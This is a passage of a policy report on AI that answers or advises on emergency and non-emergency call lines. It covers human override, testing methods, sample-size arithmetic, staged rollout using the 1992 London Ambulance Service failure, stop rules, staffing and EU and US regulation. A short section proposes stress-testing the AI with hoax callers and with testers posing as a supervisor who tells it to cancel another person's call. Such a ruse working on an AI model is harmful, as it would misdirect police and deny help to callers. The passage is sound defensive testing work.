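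Raising the urgency of a police call isn't always safe, because it can lead officers to expect violence. An AI that disagrees with the call-taker on such a call should alert a supervisor and leave the priority unchanged until someone has decided.

### Making human agreement count

Seattle already follows half of this rule, because its AI can't lower a call's urgency unless a call-taker agrees. But agreement is a weak safeguard if the call-taker sees the AI's prompt before judging the call and just accepts it. Suppose the AI and the call-taker would each wrongly send 5% of emergencies to the nurse line. If they judge separately and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both make that mistake in only 0.25% of emergencies. If the call-taker always follows the AI, the figure is 5%, the same as if the AI decided alone.

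A better design would have the call-taker choose a code before seeing any suggestion to lower it. This adds a few seconds to a call that is probably not urgent. The call-taker and the AI will still make some of the same mistakes, because a caller who says that a gasping patient is breathing can mislead both. Alerts that raise the urgency should appear immediately, because they are meant to save time.

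Call-takers also need to be free to disagree with the AI. Emily Brice of Northwest Health Law Advocates told Beekman that human review could erode if call-takers had incentives to agree with it. Seattle's policy of not penalising ignored prompts helps, but a manager who praises a rise in transfers can create the same pressure to agree. Call-takers who are blamed only when they overrule a correct alert would soon learn to accept every alert, including the four in five that are false.

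Finally, a lower priority should be easy to reverse. England's handling of Category 2 calls is a good model. Patients whose clinical assessment doesn't happen in time return to their original place in the ambulance queue. In Seattle, a similar rule would put a diverted caller back in the 911 system if no nurse or ambulance had reached them within a set time. Anyone who called 911 again, as Hogan did, would get a fresh assessment from a call-taker, with the AI's nurse-line prompt switched off.

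## Testing the system before it takes live calls

Before callers depend on an AI, the centre needs to know how often it fails, whether the AI advises call-takers or closes calls alone. Five tests can help, ordered roughly from cheapest to most realistic. An AI that fails a test shouldn't go on to the next until its makers have fixed the fault.

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
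| Hazard analysis | How the service could hurt someone, including ways nobody has seen yet | How often each failure happens |
| Replay of recorded calls | Whether the AI notices emergencies in real callers' speech | How those callers would have answered the AI's own questions |
| Simulated callers | Faults in the AI's questioning across thousands of varied calls | How real people behave |
| Actors and volunteers | Whether the whole service works, from ringing to handover | Rare failures, and the effect of real fear |
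| Silent running | How the AI does on today's callers and equipment | How callers respond when the AI speaks |

### Hazard analysis

A hazard analysis lists the ways a service could harm someone, the causes of each, and what should prevent it. It needs to cover the phone system, the queue and the staff as well as the AI, because an AI that hands over a call correctly would pass any test of the AI alone, even if the call then joined the wrong queue.

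The results belong in a safety case, a written argument with evidence that the system is safe enough to use. In England, the standard DCB0160 requires one from health organisations that deploy new IT. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a hospital project that first ran its AI silently, then used the results to prepare its safety case. A call centre could do the same, assigning a test to each hazard and replacing its guesses with measured rates as results come in.

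### Replaying recorded calls

In a replay, the centre plays old calls to the AI and notes when the AI would have handed over the call. The callers are real, with their own accents and background noise, and the centre often knows how the case turned out.

The recordings must be new to the AI. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) compared two triage tools for patients on 10,030 hospital records. One used a language model throughout, and the other combined fixed yes-or-no questions with a statistical model of urgency. The researchers had fitted that statistical model to the same records, which probably raised its score, but it still did worse than the language model.

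The choice of test calls also matters. All the patients in those records had been admitted to hospital, and only 43 were at the two least urgent levels, so the test couldn't show whether either tool could safely tell someone to stay at home. A centre that replays only its most memorable emergencies won't learn how often the system hands over calls needlessly.

A recording also has no answer to a question that the original call-taker didn't ask. Treating a missing answer as "no" is as misleading here as on a live call. In separate simulated interviews by Heerschap and colleagues, the fixed-question tool received a "no" for every symptom missing from the patient's notes, and 78% of all the answers it received were "no". There is no way to tell how many of those were correct. Testers should stop scoring the AI's questioning in a replay once the AI would have asked a different question from the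 call-taker.

### Simulated callers and DispatchMAS

A second AI can play the caller in tests and answer any question the dispatcher asks. Li and colleagues built DispatchMAS this way, with one language model as the caller and another as the dispatcher. The caller model gets a background story based on the records of a critical-care patient and plays one of six roles, such as a relative, a bystander or someone with limited English. After each turn, a classifier picks one of 32 complaints, and the system gives the dispatcher model the instructions for that complaint.

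Four physicians rated 100 simulated calls. The dispatcher contacted the right additional services, such as police or fire, in 94% of cases. It told callers to ring back if necessary in 97% and gave advice in 91%. The physicians rated the number of questions less highly, judging it only acceptable in 37% of cases.

These are good results for a training tool, one of the uses Li and colleagues propose. They are weak evidence of safety, because none of the seven questions on the rating form covered whether the dispatcher had missed an emergency or chosen the wrong priority. The physicians also differed significantly on two of the seven, including whether the dispatcher had contacted the right services, so the 94% depends partly on who did the rating.

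The simulated calls were also easier than real ones. They were text only, with no noise or misheard words. Five real 911 transcripts shaped the style of both the caller and the dispatcher, so the two models may have suited each other unusually well. Li and colleagues calculated the reported response time of 1.8 seconds for life-threatening cases from the number of utterances, rather than measuring it.

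Simulated callers tend to be too helpful. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 AI simulators brought the same 165 customer-service problems to the same AI agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Only 1% of the messages from one simulator, GPT-4o, were short, compared with 29% of people's. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. When one model was told to behave more like the people in the study, some of its habits improved but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

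The gap may be wider in medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), 1,298 people in the UK worked through written medical scenarios, most of them with help from a language model. Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The figure for simulated users was 60.7%, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did. Newer models than the 2024 ones tested may draw out information better, but that doesn't make the simulated patients more realistic.

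*Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?* (2025), however, reports that GPT-4o played patients much as three physicians did, and that swapping it for another simulator left the tested models' relative performance largely unchanged. But physicians know which details matter, so they are probably easier to interview than most callers.

Simulation therefore seems useful for finding faults and comparing versions of an AI, but not for estimating how many emergencies it will miss. Zhou and colleagues suggest testing broadly with simulators, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people. The simulated calls should at least include sound. *TriageSim* (Srirag, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) generated about 800 triage conversations with matching audio and adjustable hesitations. Models' urgency ratings for these conversations agreed only modestly with the correct levels, whether the models used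 the original text, a transcript of the audio or the audio itself.

### Actors and volunteers

People can test things that simulators can't, such as a bad line, a long silence or the moment when a call-taker joins. Professional actors are expensive, though, and can't represent every kind of patient, as Elhilali, Ngo and colleagues (2025) note in *Large Language Model–Based Patient Simulation to Foster Communication Skills*. Volunteers from the area may be better, because they bring their own accents and know the street names. They needn't cost much. Bean and colleagues paid their participants £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total.

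Volunteers should describe a given situation in their own words, since small differences in wording can change the advice. Two participants in Bean and colleagues' study described a bleed around the brain to the model in very similar terms. One got advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

One staged call proves very little. CBS 58's *Waukesha County dispatch center to use AI to answer non-emergency calls* describes a test in which a Wisconsin television station called a non-emergency line about chest pain, and the AI transferred the call. An AI that missed 95% of emergencies would still pass such a test one time in 20.

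Testers should run staged calls through a copy of the live system, with call-takers assigned to receive the handovers, so that no real caller waits behind a staged one. They should also switch the AI off partway through some calls to see whether those calls reach a person.

### Silent running

In silent running, the system processes live calls and records its output without showing it to anyone. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) shows why this is worth doing even after good results on old data. The study's model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance, it scored 0.90 on held-back images but 0.50 in its first silent run. It flagged every kidney in that run, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was zero.

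The main cause was a change of image file format. When the researchers converted the new images to the old format, the score rose to 0.85. They then retrained the model and tested it on new patients in a second silent run, where it scored 0.91. An AI that handles emergency calls could fail for a similarly mundane reason, for example if a centre's stored recordings are compressed differently from its live audio. The second run is as important as the first, because a fix that works on the calls that revealed the fault may not work on others.

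Silent running, in which the AI listens while a human handles the call, suits an AI that advises call-takers because the AI does the same job as it would in use. Only a live trial like Copenhagen's can show whether call-takers will act on the advice. Silent running is a less complete test of an AI that talks to callers, because a human asks the questions. The centre learns when the AI would have handed over based on the human's conversation with the caller, but not when it would do so in a conversation of its own.

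Healthcare has no formal guidance on how to run a silent trial, and methods vary widely, according to the review *Clinical AI Beyond Development*. A centre should therefore write down beforehand how long the trial will last and what will count as a failure. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends checking results for each patient group at this stage and testing the AI on deliberately difficult inputs.

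### Eight failures to score separately

Each failure below harms different people and has a different remedy, so each needs its own rate.

| Failure | What to count | Where to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed emergency | Emergencies the AI would close or keep, as a share of all emergencies | Replay and silent running |
| Late handover | Seconds from the first sign of danger until a person speaks to the caller | Replay for the trigger, volunteers for the rest |
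| Wrong location | Addresses that would send a crew to the wrong place, as a share of calls needing a crew | Replay, and volunteers reading local addresses |
| Unsafe advice | Calls with a harmful instruction, as a share of calls with any advice | Simulated callers and volunteers |
| Needless handover | Routine calls passed to a person, as a share of all routine calls | Silent running |
| Abandoned call | Callers who hang up before they have an answer or a person | Volunteers, though only live calls give a true rate |
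| Outage | Calls that fail to reach a person after the AI stops | Deliberate shutdowns |
| Deception by a hoax caller | False reports that get a response sent or obtain private information | Volunteers with invented stories |

Hoax calls need special care because a false report of a shooting can send armed police to an innocent person's home. Testers should also try posing as a supervisor who tells the AI to cancel someone else's call. But an AI that becomes more suspicious may reject real callers with strange stories. The centre should therefore test each version of the AI for both how well it detects hoaxes and how often it misses real emergencies.

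A single accuracy figure doesn't show most of these failures, and neither does a share of calls resolved, such as Volusia County's 98.5%. Even a rate for one kind of failure can mislead if it combines all patients. The better of the two tools that Heerschap and colleagues tested under-triaged 13.1% of patients overall, but 26.3% of those with acute neurological complaints and 67.1% of those at the most urgent level. The 67.1% is less alarming than it looks, because nearly all of those patients were placed only one level too low, and the nurses who set the correct level could see the patients and had their vital signs.

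The circumstances of the call matter as well. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025) studied 98,946 calls in England that clinicians had triaged by phone, and treated hospital admission as the sign of a possible miss. The odds of admission were 71% higher for calls between midnight and 6 a.m. than at the reference time of day, and 66% higher for calls under five minutes than for calls of 10 to 15 minutes. One provider's odds were 5.6 times another's, and individual clinicians differed even more.

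A centre should split its test results by the patient's complaint, time of day, call length, whether the caller was with the patient, and the caller's age, sex, language and accent. It should look first at the results for the groups that call-takers and speech recognisers already serve worst.

### How many calls are enough

Suppose an AI misses a share *p* of emergencies. If calls are independent, the chance that it misses none of *n* emergencies is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that would still produce a perfect result at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound, so

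(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

To show that the AI misses fewer than one emergency in 1,000, a centre needs to test it on about 3,000 emergencies without a miss. If 2% of the calls to a non-emergency line are emergencies, finding that many takes about 150,000 calls.

On the same assumption, the 35,000 calls that CBS News reported for Lake County's AI included about 700 emergencies. If the AI missed none of them, that would show only that it misses fewer than about 0.4% of emergencies, or one in 230. The centre answers over 670,000 calls a year on all its lines, according to Lake County Emergency Communications, so it would receive 150,000 in about 12 weeks. The non-emergency line alone would take longer to receive that many.

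A test that allows no misses also fails many good systems. An AI that misses one emergency in 3,000 on average has only a 37% chance of handling 3,000 test emergencies without a miss. A larger test can allow a few misses and still give the same protection against passing a bad system.

| Misses allowed | Emergencies needed to show a rate under 1 in 1,000 | Calls needed if 2% are emergencies | Chance that an AI with a true rate of 1 in 3,000 passes |
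|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 150,000 | 37% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 237,000 | 53% |
| 3 | 7,750 | 388,000 | 74% |

The centre has to choose a row before it starts the test, because extending the test after each miss would give a bad system several chances to pass.

Running the same case again doesn't increase the sample size. Heerschap and colleagues ran 40 written cases 20 times each. Those 800 runs are a good test of whether a tool answers consistently, but they cover only 40 patients. A perfect result would put the upper bound on the error rate at about 7%, whereas counting all 800 runs would wrongly put it at 0.4%. A consistent tool also isn't necessarily accurate, since the one that gave the same urgency level every time made more mistakes than the other.

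Breaking the results down by caller group requires an even larger test. If callers with limited English account for 5% of emergencies, a test with 3,000 emergencies includes only 150 of theirs, and even if the system misses none of them, the result shows only that its miss rate for that group is below 2%. A centre can add staged calls for small groups, but should report those results separately.

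Recordings from the 911 line contain far more emergencies than those from the non-emergency line, and a centre could replay 3,000 of them in days. But an AI could catch every emergency in the 911 recordings and still miss many on the non-emergency line. People who dial 911 usually say immediately that something is wrong, whereas a man who calls the non-emergency line about a noisy neighbour may mention only in passing that he feels faint.

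### When nobody knows what happened next

The calculation assumes that the centre can identify every emergency in the test, which it often can't. During silent running, it would normally rely on the call-taker's decision. *AI as an intervention* explains that a silent trial can use such an early sign when the final outcome is unknown. But if call-takers overlook 10% of the emergencies on a non-emergency line, and the AI overlooks the same ones, they will have missed about 333 emergencies by the time they have identified 3,000. The AI would get a perfect score and a bound of one miss in 1,000 emergencies, even though it had missed one in ten.

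The problem gets worse once the AI closes calls itself, because no crew or call-taker records what was wrong. There are three ways to find out, but all are incomplete.

| Method | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Linked hospital and death records | Callers who later died or needed treatment, even if they sounded well | Violence, and callers the centre can't identify |
| Callbacks | Problems that appear in no official record | People who don't answer, including those too ill to pick up |
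| Blinded expert review | Signs of danger that the AI heard and ignored | Emergencies that the caller never hinted at |

Testers can check the most calls by linking them to patients' later health records. *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19* matched NHS 111 callers to these records by NHS number, and found 310 callers who had received low-urgency advice and later died or needed organ support. The US has no national patient number, so a call centre there may have only the number someone called from to match with.

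Records also need interpretation, because a serious outcome doesn't prove that the call was triaged wrongly. Only about a quarter of the serious outcomes in that study came within 72 hours of the call, so many of the 310 may have been fairly well when they rang. A hospital visit is even weaker evidence of a triage error. Lewis, Stone and colleagues (2021), in *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice*, linked 3.6 million calls to emergency department visits and found that 11% of patients went there although the service had advised self-care or primary care. Some needed to go, but others may just have wanted to see someone.

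Two sensible definitions of a miss can pick out different patients. Sexton and colleagues studied people whom clinicians had triaged as not needing care within six hours. Of these, 493 needed very urgent or immediate care when they reached an emergency department, and 1,477 were admitted to hospital within 24 hours. Only about 245 were in both groups. Most of those admitted went home within a day, so admission alone seems too broad a definition.

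Heerschap and colleagues also object that a patient rightly treated as urgent may recover because of that treatment, and so look like a false alarm in the records. This is a good reason not to use outcomes to count needless handovers. The problem matters less for closed calls, because those callers got no urgent treatment that could hide the mistake.

Callbacks can reach people who never went to hospital, but random callbacks find few misses. In the earlier example of an AI with 95% sensitivity, about one closed call in 1,000 was a miss, so staff would have to reach 3,000 callers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. It would be better to call back a small random sample and concentrate on calls that look risky, especially those from people who ring again. In the COVID-19 study, patients with serious outcomes who had contacted the service three or more times had four times the odds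 of having first received low-urgency advice. Staff should take care when calling back about possible violence, since the wrong person may pick up.

Of the three methods, only expert review judges the AI's decision by the information available at the time. The reviewers shouldn't know what the AI decided or what happened later, because a call sounds more alarming to someone who knows that the caller died. The centre can stop each recording just before the decision and ask two reviewers separately whether a person should have taken the call. A third can settle disagreements. Volusia County has one supervisor who oversees the calls its AI handled, according to Police1. This supervision is useful but not blind, because the supervisor knows that the AI classified the calls as routine.

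Experts also disagree with each other. Two critical-care physicians gave the same score 67.9% of the time for one of Heerschap and colleagues' tools and 48.7% for the other, though most differences were a single point on a six-point scale. A centre can check its reviewers by adding old calls that were certainly emergencies to the calls they review. If the reviewers miss one in 20 of those, they probably miss at least one in 20 of the emergencies among the calls the AI closed.

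Software can't yet replace the reviewers. When Heerschap and colleagues had GPT-5.2 grade the tools, its scores correlated only weakly with the physicians'. Also giving it answers written by clinicians raised the correlation for triage advice from 0.31 to 0.73, but a clinician has to write those answers for each call.

The most practical combination is probably to link records for every caller the centre can identify and have experts review all suspicious calls and a random sample of the rest. Callbacks can fill some of the gaps, mainly for police matters.

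### A pass standard

A centre should set its pass standard before it sees any results, or it may settle for whatever the AI achieved. For an AI that closes calls on a non-emergency line, a reasonable standard has four parts:

1. The 95% upper bound on missed emergencies is below one in 1,000.
2. The same bound is below one in 100 for each main type of call and group of callers, which takes about 300 emergencies in each.
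3. In staged outages and silent calls, every caller reaches a person, and no staged hoax gets the AI to send a response by itself.
4. The AI makes few enough needless handovers that 90% of callers with a likely emergency still reach a person within 15 seconds.

A missed emergency here means a call that the AI would have closed or kept, but that blinded reviewers or later records show needed a person. The AI only has to notice that something might be wrong, without working out what, and this is much easier than recognising a cardiac arrest.

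The table compares the first limit with a looser one and a stricter one, for a line that takes 200,000 calls a year, 2% of them emergencies.

| Limit on missed emergencies | Misses a year at the limit | Emergencies needed, with no misses | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 40 | 300 | 4 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 3,000 | 9 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4 | 30,000 | 7.5 years |

A centre could test for the looser limit in just a month, but that limit would accept up to 36 more missed emergencies a year. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a needless handover, avoiding those misses would justify up to 36,000 extra handovers a year, or 18% of all calls. Most systems could probably become much more cautious with fewer extra handovers than that.

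Moving to the stricter limit would avoid at most another 3.6 misses a year, which on the same ratio justifies extra handovers for less than 2% of calls. Proving that the AI meets that limit would also take 7.5 years. By then the AI would be long out of date, and callers would have spent those years in the old queue. Replaying old recordings could shorten the wait, but the centre would need millions of them, and someone would have to identify the emergencies among them.

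It is fair in principle to require only that the AI match call-takers, as a vendor may argue, but human results vary greatly with the service and the measure used. Among callers with suspected COVID-19, the 999 service that Marincowitz and colleagues studied missed 5% of serious cases, while the 111 service missed 26%. An AI could fall far short of the 999 result and still easily beat the 111 result.

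The centre can avoid this by having the same reviewers judge a sample of its own call-takers' non-emergency calls. If the call-takers miss more than one in 1,000, the authority could reasonably approve an AI that does clearly better, even if the AI doesn't meet the limit. If it does approve one, the authority should publish both rates.

A small centre with 20,000 non-emergency calls a year would need 7.5 years to collect 3,000 emergencies. Several small centres could pool their results if they use the same version of the AI with the same settings and protocol. Each would still need its own short silent run, because faults like the file-format one that Kwong and colleagues describe can appear at one site and not another. Until the pooled results are in, the AI could still take down the details of each call, with a call-taker speaking to the caller before the call ends.

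## Going live in stages, monitoring and accountability

An AI that has passed every test still hasn't completed a real emergency call on its own. It is safest to start with a few calls at a time, with people ready to take over. London's ambulance service did the opposite when it launched new dispatch software in 1992, and the official inquiry explains in unusual detail what went wrong.

### How London's dispatch system failed

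The London software wasn't AI. It tracked ambulances, chose one for each call and sent it, usually without a human decision. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) gives the sequence:

1. Managers planned to switch everything on in January 1992, but the software wasn't ready. They introduced it in pieces over the next nine months, with people still choosing the ambulances. Screens froze, the software failed to identify every 53rd vehicle, and one incident got no ambulance because a printer was off.
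2. At 7 a.m. on 26 October, they moved to the full system. They removed the paper backup, rearranged the control room, merged three divisions into one and used only the ambulances that the computer proposed.
3. Staff coped while calls were few. As calls increased, the computer lost track of more and more ambulances. It sent several to one incident, or one that wasn't the nearest, which left fewer for everyone else.
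4. Error messages piled up faster than staff could clear them and slowed the computer further. Patients rang again to ask where their ambulance was, and the average wait for an answer peaked at about 10 minutes.
5. On the afternoon of 27 October, the service went back to letting people choose the ambulances.
6. Shortly after 2 a.m. on 4 November, the computer locked up. Three weeks earlier, a programmer had left in some code that used up a little memory with every dispatch. The backup computer didn't take over, because nobody had set it up for this way of working. Staff switched to paper, and few patients suffered because the hour was quiet.

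The health secretary, Virginia Bottomley, at first blamed "exceptional circumstances", according to Hansard (1992), the record of Parliament. The inquiry found nothing exceptional about demand. On both days, ambulances carried fewer patients than October's daily average. The failure itself caused most of the extra load, and calls were only 6% above average after an adjustment for people ringing again.

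The inquiry also concluded that the computer worked as designed on the first two days. But the design needed near-perfect information about every ambulance. An AI that is safe only when its speech recogniser gets every address right has the same weakness.

Managers went ahead with 81 known faults open. The service had classed two of them as faults that would keep the system from working in real use. The chief executive had assured the regional authority that there was no evidence the software would prove unreliable. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's inquiry team replied that a critical system needs positive proof from testing, which nobody had sought. A review in March had called for a test of the communications at full volume, but the board never received the review.

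It is unclear how many people died. *Safety failure*, an account on a Cambridge University site, puts the number at about 20, but that figure is unconfirmed. The inquiry pointed out that no coroner's court had found that a late ambulance caused a death. That is a strict test, so the lack of such a finding doesn't prove that nobody died.

The inquiry recommended introducing any replacement in steps and proving each one before starting the next. London had used steps of a kind, and they exposed many of the faults. The steps gave little protection because nobody had to fix those faults before moving on. The last step also changed so much at once that staff could no longer spot and correct the computer's mistakes.

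### Widening in steps

A non-emergency line could introduce its AI in the four stages below, changing one thing at a time. The AI should move to the next stage only when it has met the condition for doing so, however long that takes.

| Stage | Calls the AI takes | What people do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One low-risk type, such as towing, in hours when call-takers are free | A call-taker listens to every call and can cut in | 300 calls in a row without a fault that could have harmed someone |
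| 2 | The same type at all hours | A reviewer hears every closed call the same day | Four weeks, including a surge, with 90% of urgent handovers reaching a person within 15 seconds |
| 3 | More types, added one at a time | A reviewer hears every closed call of the newest type | Each type meets the first two conditions by itself |
| 4 | All approved types | Reviewers hear a random sample and every suspicious call | None, because monitoring continues |

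If a fault affects one call in 100, there is a 95% chance that it will appear within 300 calls. A first stage of that length catches common faults that appear only when real callers talk to the AI, such as people hanging up during the greeting. It doesn't replace the earlier test on 3,000 emergencies. It saves no staff time, since a call-taker hears every call, but 300 three-minute calls take only 15 hours.

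The first stage should run when there are spare call-takers, which may not be in the middle of the night. In the English study of phone triage, patients who rang between midnight and 6 a.m. were more likely to be hospitalised. Good results in quiet hours also prove little about busy ones, as London's first morning showed, so the AI should handle a surge before it takes a second type of call.

New Orleans followed part of this pattern with its crash filter. According to Fox News, the centre tested the filter for several months before the three-month review of every call, and still audits it.

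Maryland has written stages into law for its 311 information lines. Under the Maryland General Assembly's *3–1–1 Systems* (2026), four counties will get a text chatbot by 30 June 2027 and a voice system by 1 December 2027. A board must then evaluate both and plan any expansion by July 2028. Starting with text in a few counties is sensible, but the deadlines don't depend on meeting safety conditions. The first progress report is due on the same day as the voice systems, so it may come too late to delay them.

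### What to watch once callers depend on it

Suppose the AI closes 120,000 of the 200,000 calls a year on the line in the earlier example. If it just meets the limit of one missed emergency in 1,000, it misses four a year, or one in every 30,000 closed calls. A reviewer who listens to 300 random closed calls a week would find a missed emergency about once every two years.

The random sample can still reveal a large failure. If a fault made the AI miss 10% of emergencies, one in 300 closed calls would be a missed emergency, and the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one within three weeks. But by then the AI would have closed about 23 emergency calls, so the centre also needs a faster way to detect such a fault.

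Repeat calls should provide a warning. Staff can listen the same day to every closed call whose caller rang again within six hours, on either the non-emergency line or 911. If 3% of callers ring back, there would be about 70 of these calls a week. More than 95 in a week would be very unlikely to happen by chance, so it would be a warning even before anyone had listened to them. The centre should also look for later 911 calls from the same address, because a caller who has collapsed can't ring back.

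The New Orleans centre already checks its human call-takers in a similar way. Its reviewers listen to a random sample of incidents plus every major offence and cardiac arrest, according to the Orleans Parish Communication District's *OPCD Issues Statement in Response to WWL-TV Story*. An AI's reviewers could add to their random sample every closed call in which someone mentioned an injury, a weapon or a child alone.

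The centre should track how long the slowest tenth of handovers take, hour by hour, rather than a weekly average. Complaints are useful but will be few, especially if callers don't know they spoke to an AI. Ambulance crews, police officers and call-takers therefore need a quick way to report a call they suspect the AI mishandled.

London's contractor often changed the software to please individual users without telling the project team, and these changes introduced new faults into parts that had already passed their tests. A contract with an AI vendor should forbid unannounced changes, including changes to a language model that the vendor rents from another company.

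Before each update, the centre can replay a fixed set of recorded calls, then run the new version silently alongside the old one. A reviewer can start with the calls on which the two versions disagree. The centre should keep the old version ready for at least a month, because a short trial can miss slow faults. London's memory fault took three weeks to stop the computer.

### Who can stop it

A centre needs to be able to stop the AI partly or completely. In a partial stop, the AI still answers and takes down details, but a person speaks to each caller before the call ends. In a complete stop, every call goes straight to people. A partial stop is usually better when the AI is ending calls it shouldn't, because it doesn't make every caller start the conversation again.

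| What happens | What changes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The AI does something dangerous on a live call | A person takes that call, and the AI stops closing calls of that type | Any call-taker |
| Reviewers confirm one missed emergency | The AI stops closing calls of that type until someone finds the cause | Shift supervisor |
| Reviewers confirm two in a month | The AI stops closing calls of every type | Medical director |
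| Results get worse after an update | The old version returns | Shift supervisor |
| The AI stops responding or gives callers false information about help | Full stop | The phone system for an outage, any call-taker otherwise |

If reviewers found every miss, an AI exactly at the limit would have two or more misses in about one month out of 22. An AI that missed a third as many would have two or more in about one month out of 170, so the rule would rarely stop a good system by mistake.

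Slow handovers are harder to deal with because switching off the AI would add all its routine callers to the queue where callers with likely emergencies are already waiting too long for a person. The supervisor should first call in more staff, and keep likely emergencies at the front of the queue.

Nobody should need permission to stop the AI, but restarting it should take longer. The public authority should decide when to restart it, with written advice from someone who has no stake in the launch date. The London inquiry thought a culture of "fear of failure" might have blinded managers to fundamental problems. For the same reason, the vendor and the project's manager shouldn't be able to overrule a stop.

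### Keeping enough people to take every call back

Stopping the AI is safe only if people can answer its calls. Suppose five call-takers handle 60 three-minute calls an hour and the AI handles another 40. By the Erlang C formula used earlier, the average wait for a call-taker is 21 seconds. If the AI stops, the five face 100 calls an hour and the queue grows without limit. A sixth call-taker would bring the average wait to about 1.8 minutes and a seventh to 29 seconds, so this centre needs two more people within minutes.

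A call centre can't wait until it needs extra call-takers to hire them. New Orleans gives call-takers more than 504 hours of training, nearly 13 weeks of full-time work, before they take 911 calls alone. The extra people have to be supervisors, trainers and auditors who have kept their certification, staff on call at home, or call-takers in a neighbouring centre.

A good check is to switch the AI off once a month and time how long the extra staff take to start answering calls. The first drills should be in quiet hours and later ones in busy hours. Until the centre has passed several busy-hour drills, it shouldn't cut posts or count their salaries as savings. Call-takers should also keep taking some routine calls for practice.

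London shows the value of this kind of practice. On 4 November, staff could fall back on paper because they had used it until recently. The service had also added call-takers after the first failure.

Staff support matters too. In October 2026, a union sued to stop Onondaga County, New York, from using AI on some non-emergency calls, according to Moss's *Dispatchers Union Sues Over AI Handling Some Calls* (2026). A centre should ask what its call-takers have noticed before it dismisses their doubts, because London's control-room staff had come to expect their system to fail, and it did.

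### The rules in December 2026

The European Union has the most specific law. Its AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is intended to evaluate or classify emergency calls, or to dispatch emergency services or set their priority. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give examples, which the table compares with the uses described in this report. The last two rows are inferences from the draft's wording.

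| Use of AI | High-risk under the draft? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing calls and picking out keywords | No | It doesn't evaluate the call |
| Listening for signs of a life-threatening emergency and alerting the call-taker | Yes | It helps to classify the call, even though a person decides |
| Marking urgent callers in the queue | Yes | It sorts calls by whether they are life-threatening |
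| Filtering repeat reports of a crash on the emergency line | Probably | It classifies emergency calls as new or repeated |
| Answering a non-emergency line | Unclear | The callers aren't asking for emergency help, but the AI has to notice if they need it |

The two kinds of software in the first two rows are hard to tell apart, since both may look for the same words. A centre that buys a transcription tool should check whether a later update adds alerts. The guidelines were still a draft when the public consultation closed on 23 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page.

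Under an amending law, published on 24 July 2026 according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the high-risk duties don't apply until 2 December 2027. The European Union's text exempts systems already in use by then unless their design changes significantly. But systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, so for most emergency centres the exemption only delays the duties.

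If a triage system counts as a medical device and meets certain conditions, it is also high-risk under the rules for regulated products, which start on 2 August 2028. A vendor could argue that it therefore has eight more months to comply. The draft isn't entirely clear on how the two routes interact, so a centre should plan for the earlier date.

American rules are much less extensive. GovTech reports that there is little national policy on AI in emergency response. Maryland's law requires voice systems on 311 lines to be able to transfer callers to 911 and to the 988 crisis line, and to have clear rules for passing complex requests to people. The law doesn't cover AI that answers 911 or advises call-takers.

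Professional standards may fill some of the gap. In October 2025, APCO, the US association for public-safety communications, announced a standard on integrating AI into emergency centres. According to APCO International's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Communications*, a working group will cover training, cybersecurity, ethics and law, among other topics. That source includes news up to September 2026 but no announcement of a finished standard. APCO has also partnered with the company GovWorx to put APCO's call protocols into an AI product, so centres should check that the standard doesn't favour that kind of tool.

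APCO International's *APCO Announces the Final Approval and Publication of Quality Assurance* (2025) describes a revised quality assurance standard with new guidance on AI and automation, scoring templates, and stronger checks that reviewers score calls consistently. A centre could use those templates for its AI's calls without waiting for the AI standard.

### Telling callers

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. The requirement applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date under Article 113, so the delay to the high-risk rules doesn't affect it.

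New Orleans doesn't explicitly tell callers they're speaking to an AI, though GovTech describes the voice as obviously not human. The centre also doesn't plan to announce when AI agents begin answering 311. Not telling the public seems a mistake even on practical grounds. Axios reported that after the misleading headline in August 2026, the centre's staff had to spend the week countering fears that nobody would answer an emergency call. Seattle's years of silence about its system caused similar distrust.

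A greeting can be honest and short: "This is the county's automated assistant. Say 'person' at any time." It takes about four seconds and tells callers how to reach a person. Some will hang up or ask for a person immediately, so the centre should count them during the first stage.

When software only advises a call-taker, the centre can announce it publicly before launch, because a privacy notice shouldn't delay a cardiac arrest call. The announcement can explain what the software does, who keeps the recordings and how often it has been wrong. New Orleans has told Fox News that it doesn't upload the filter's calls to an outside language model.

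### Reporting mistakes and deciding who is liable

Once the EU's high-risk rules apply, Article 73 of the AI Act will require providers to report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died. Maryland's board must report how many 311 calls went on to 911, but the law doesn't require it to report how many should have but didn't.

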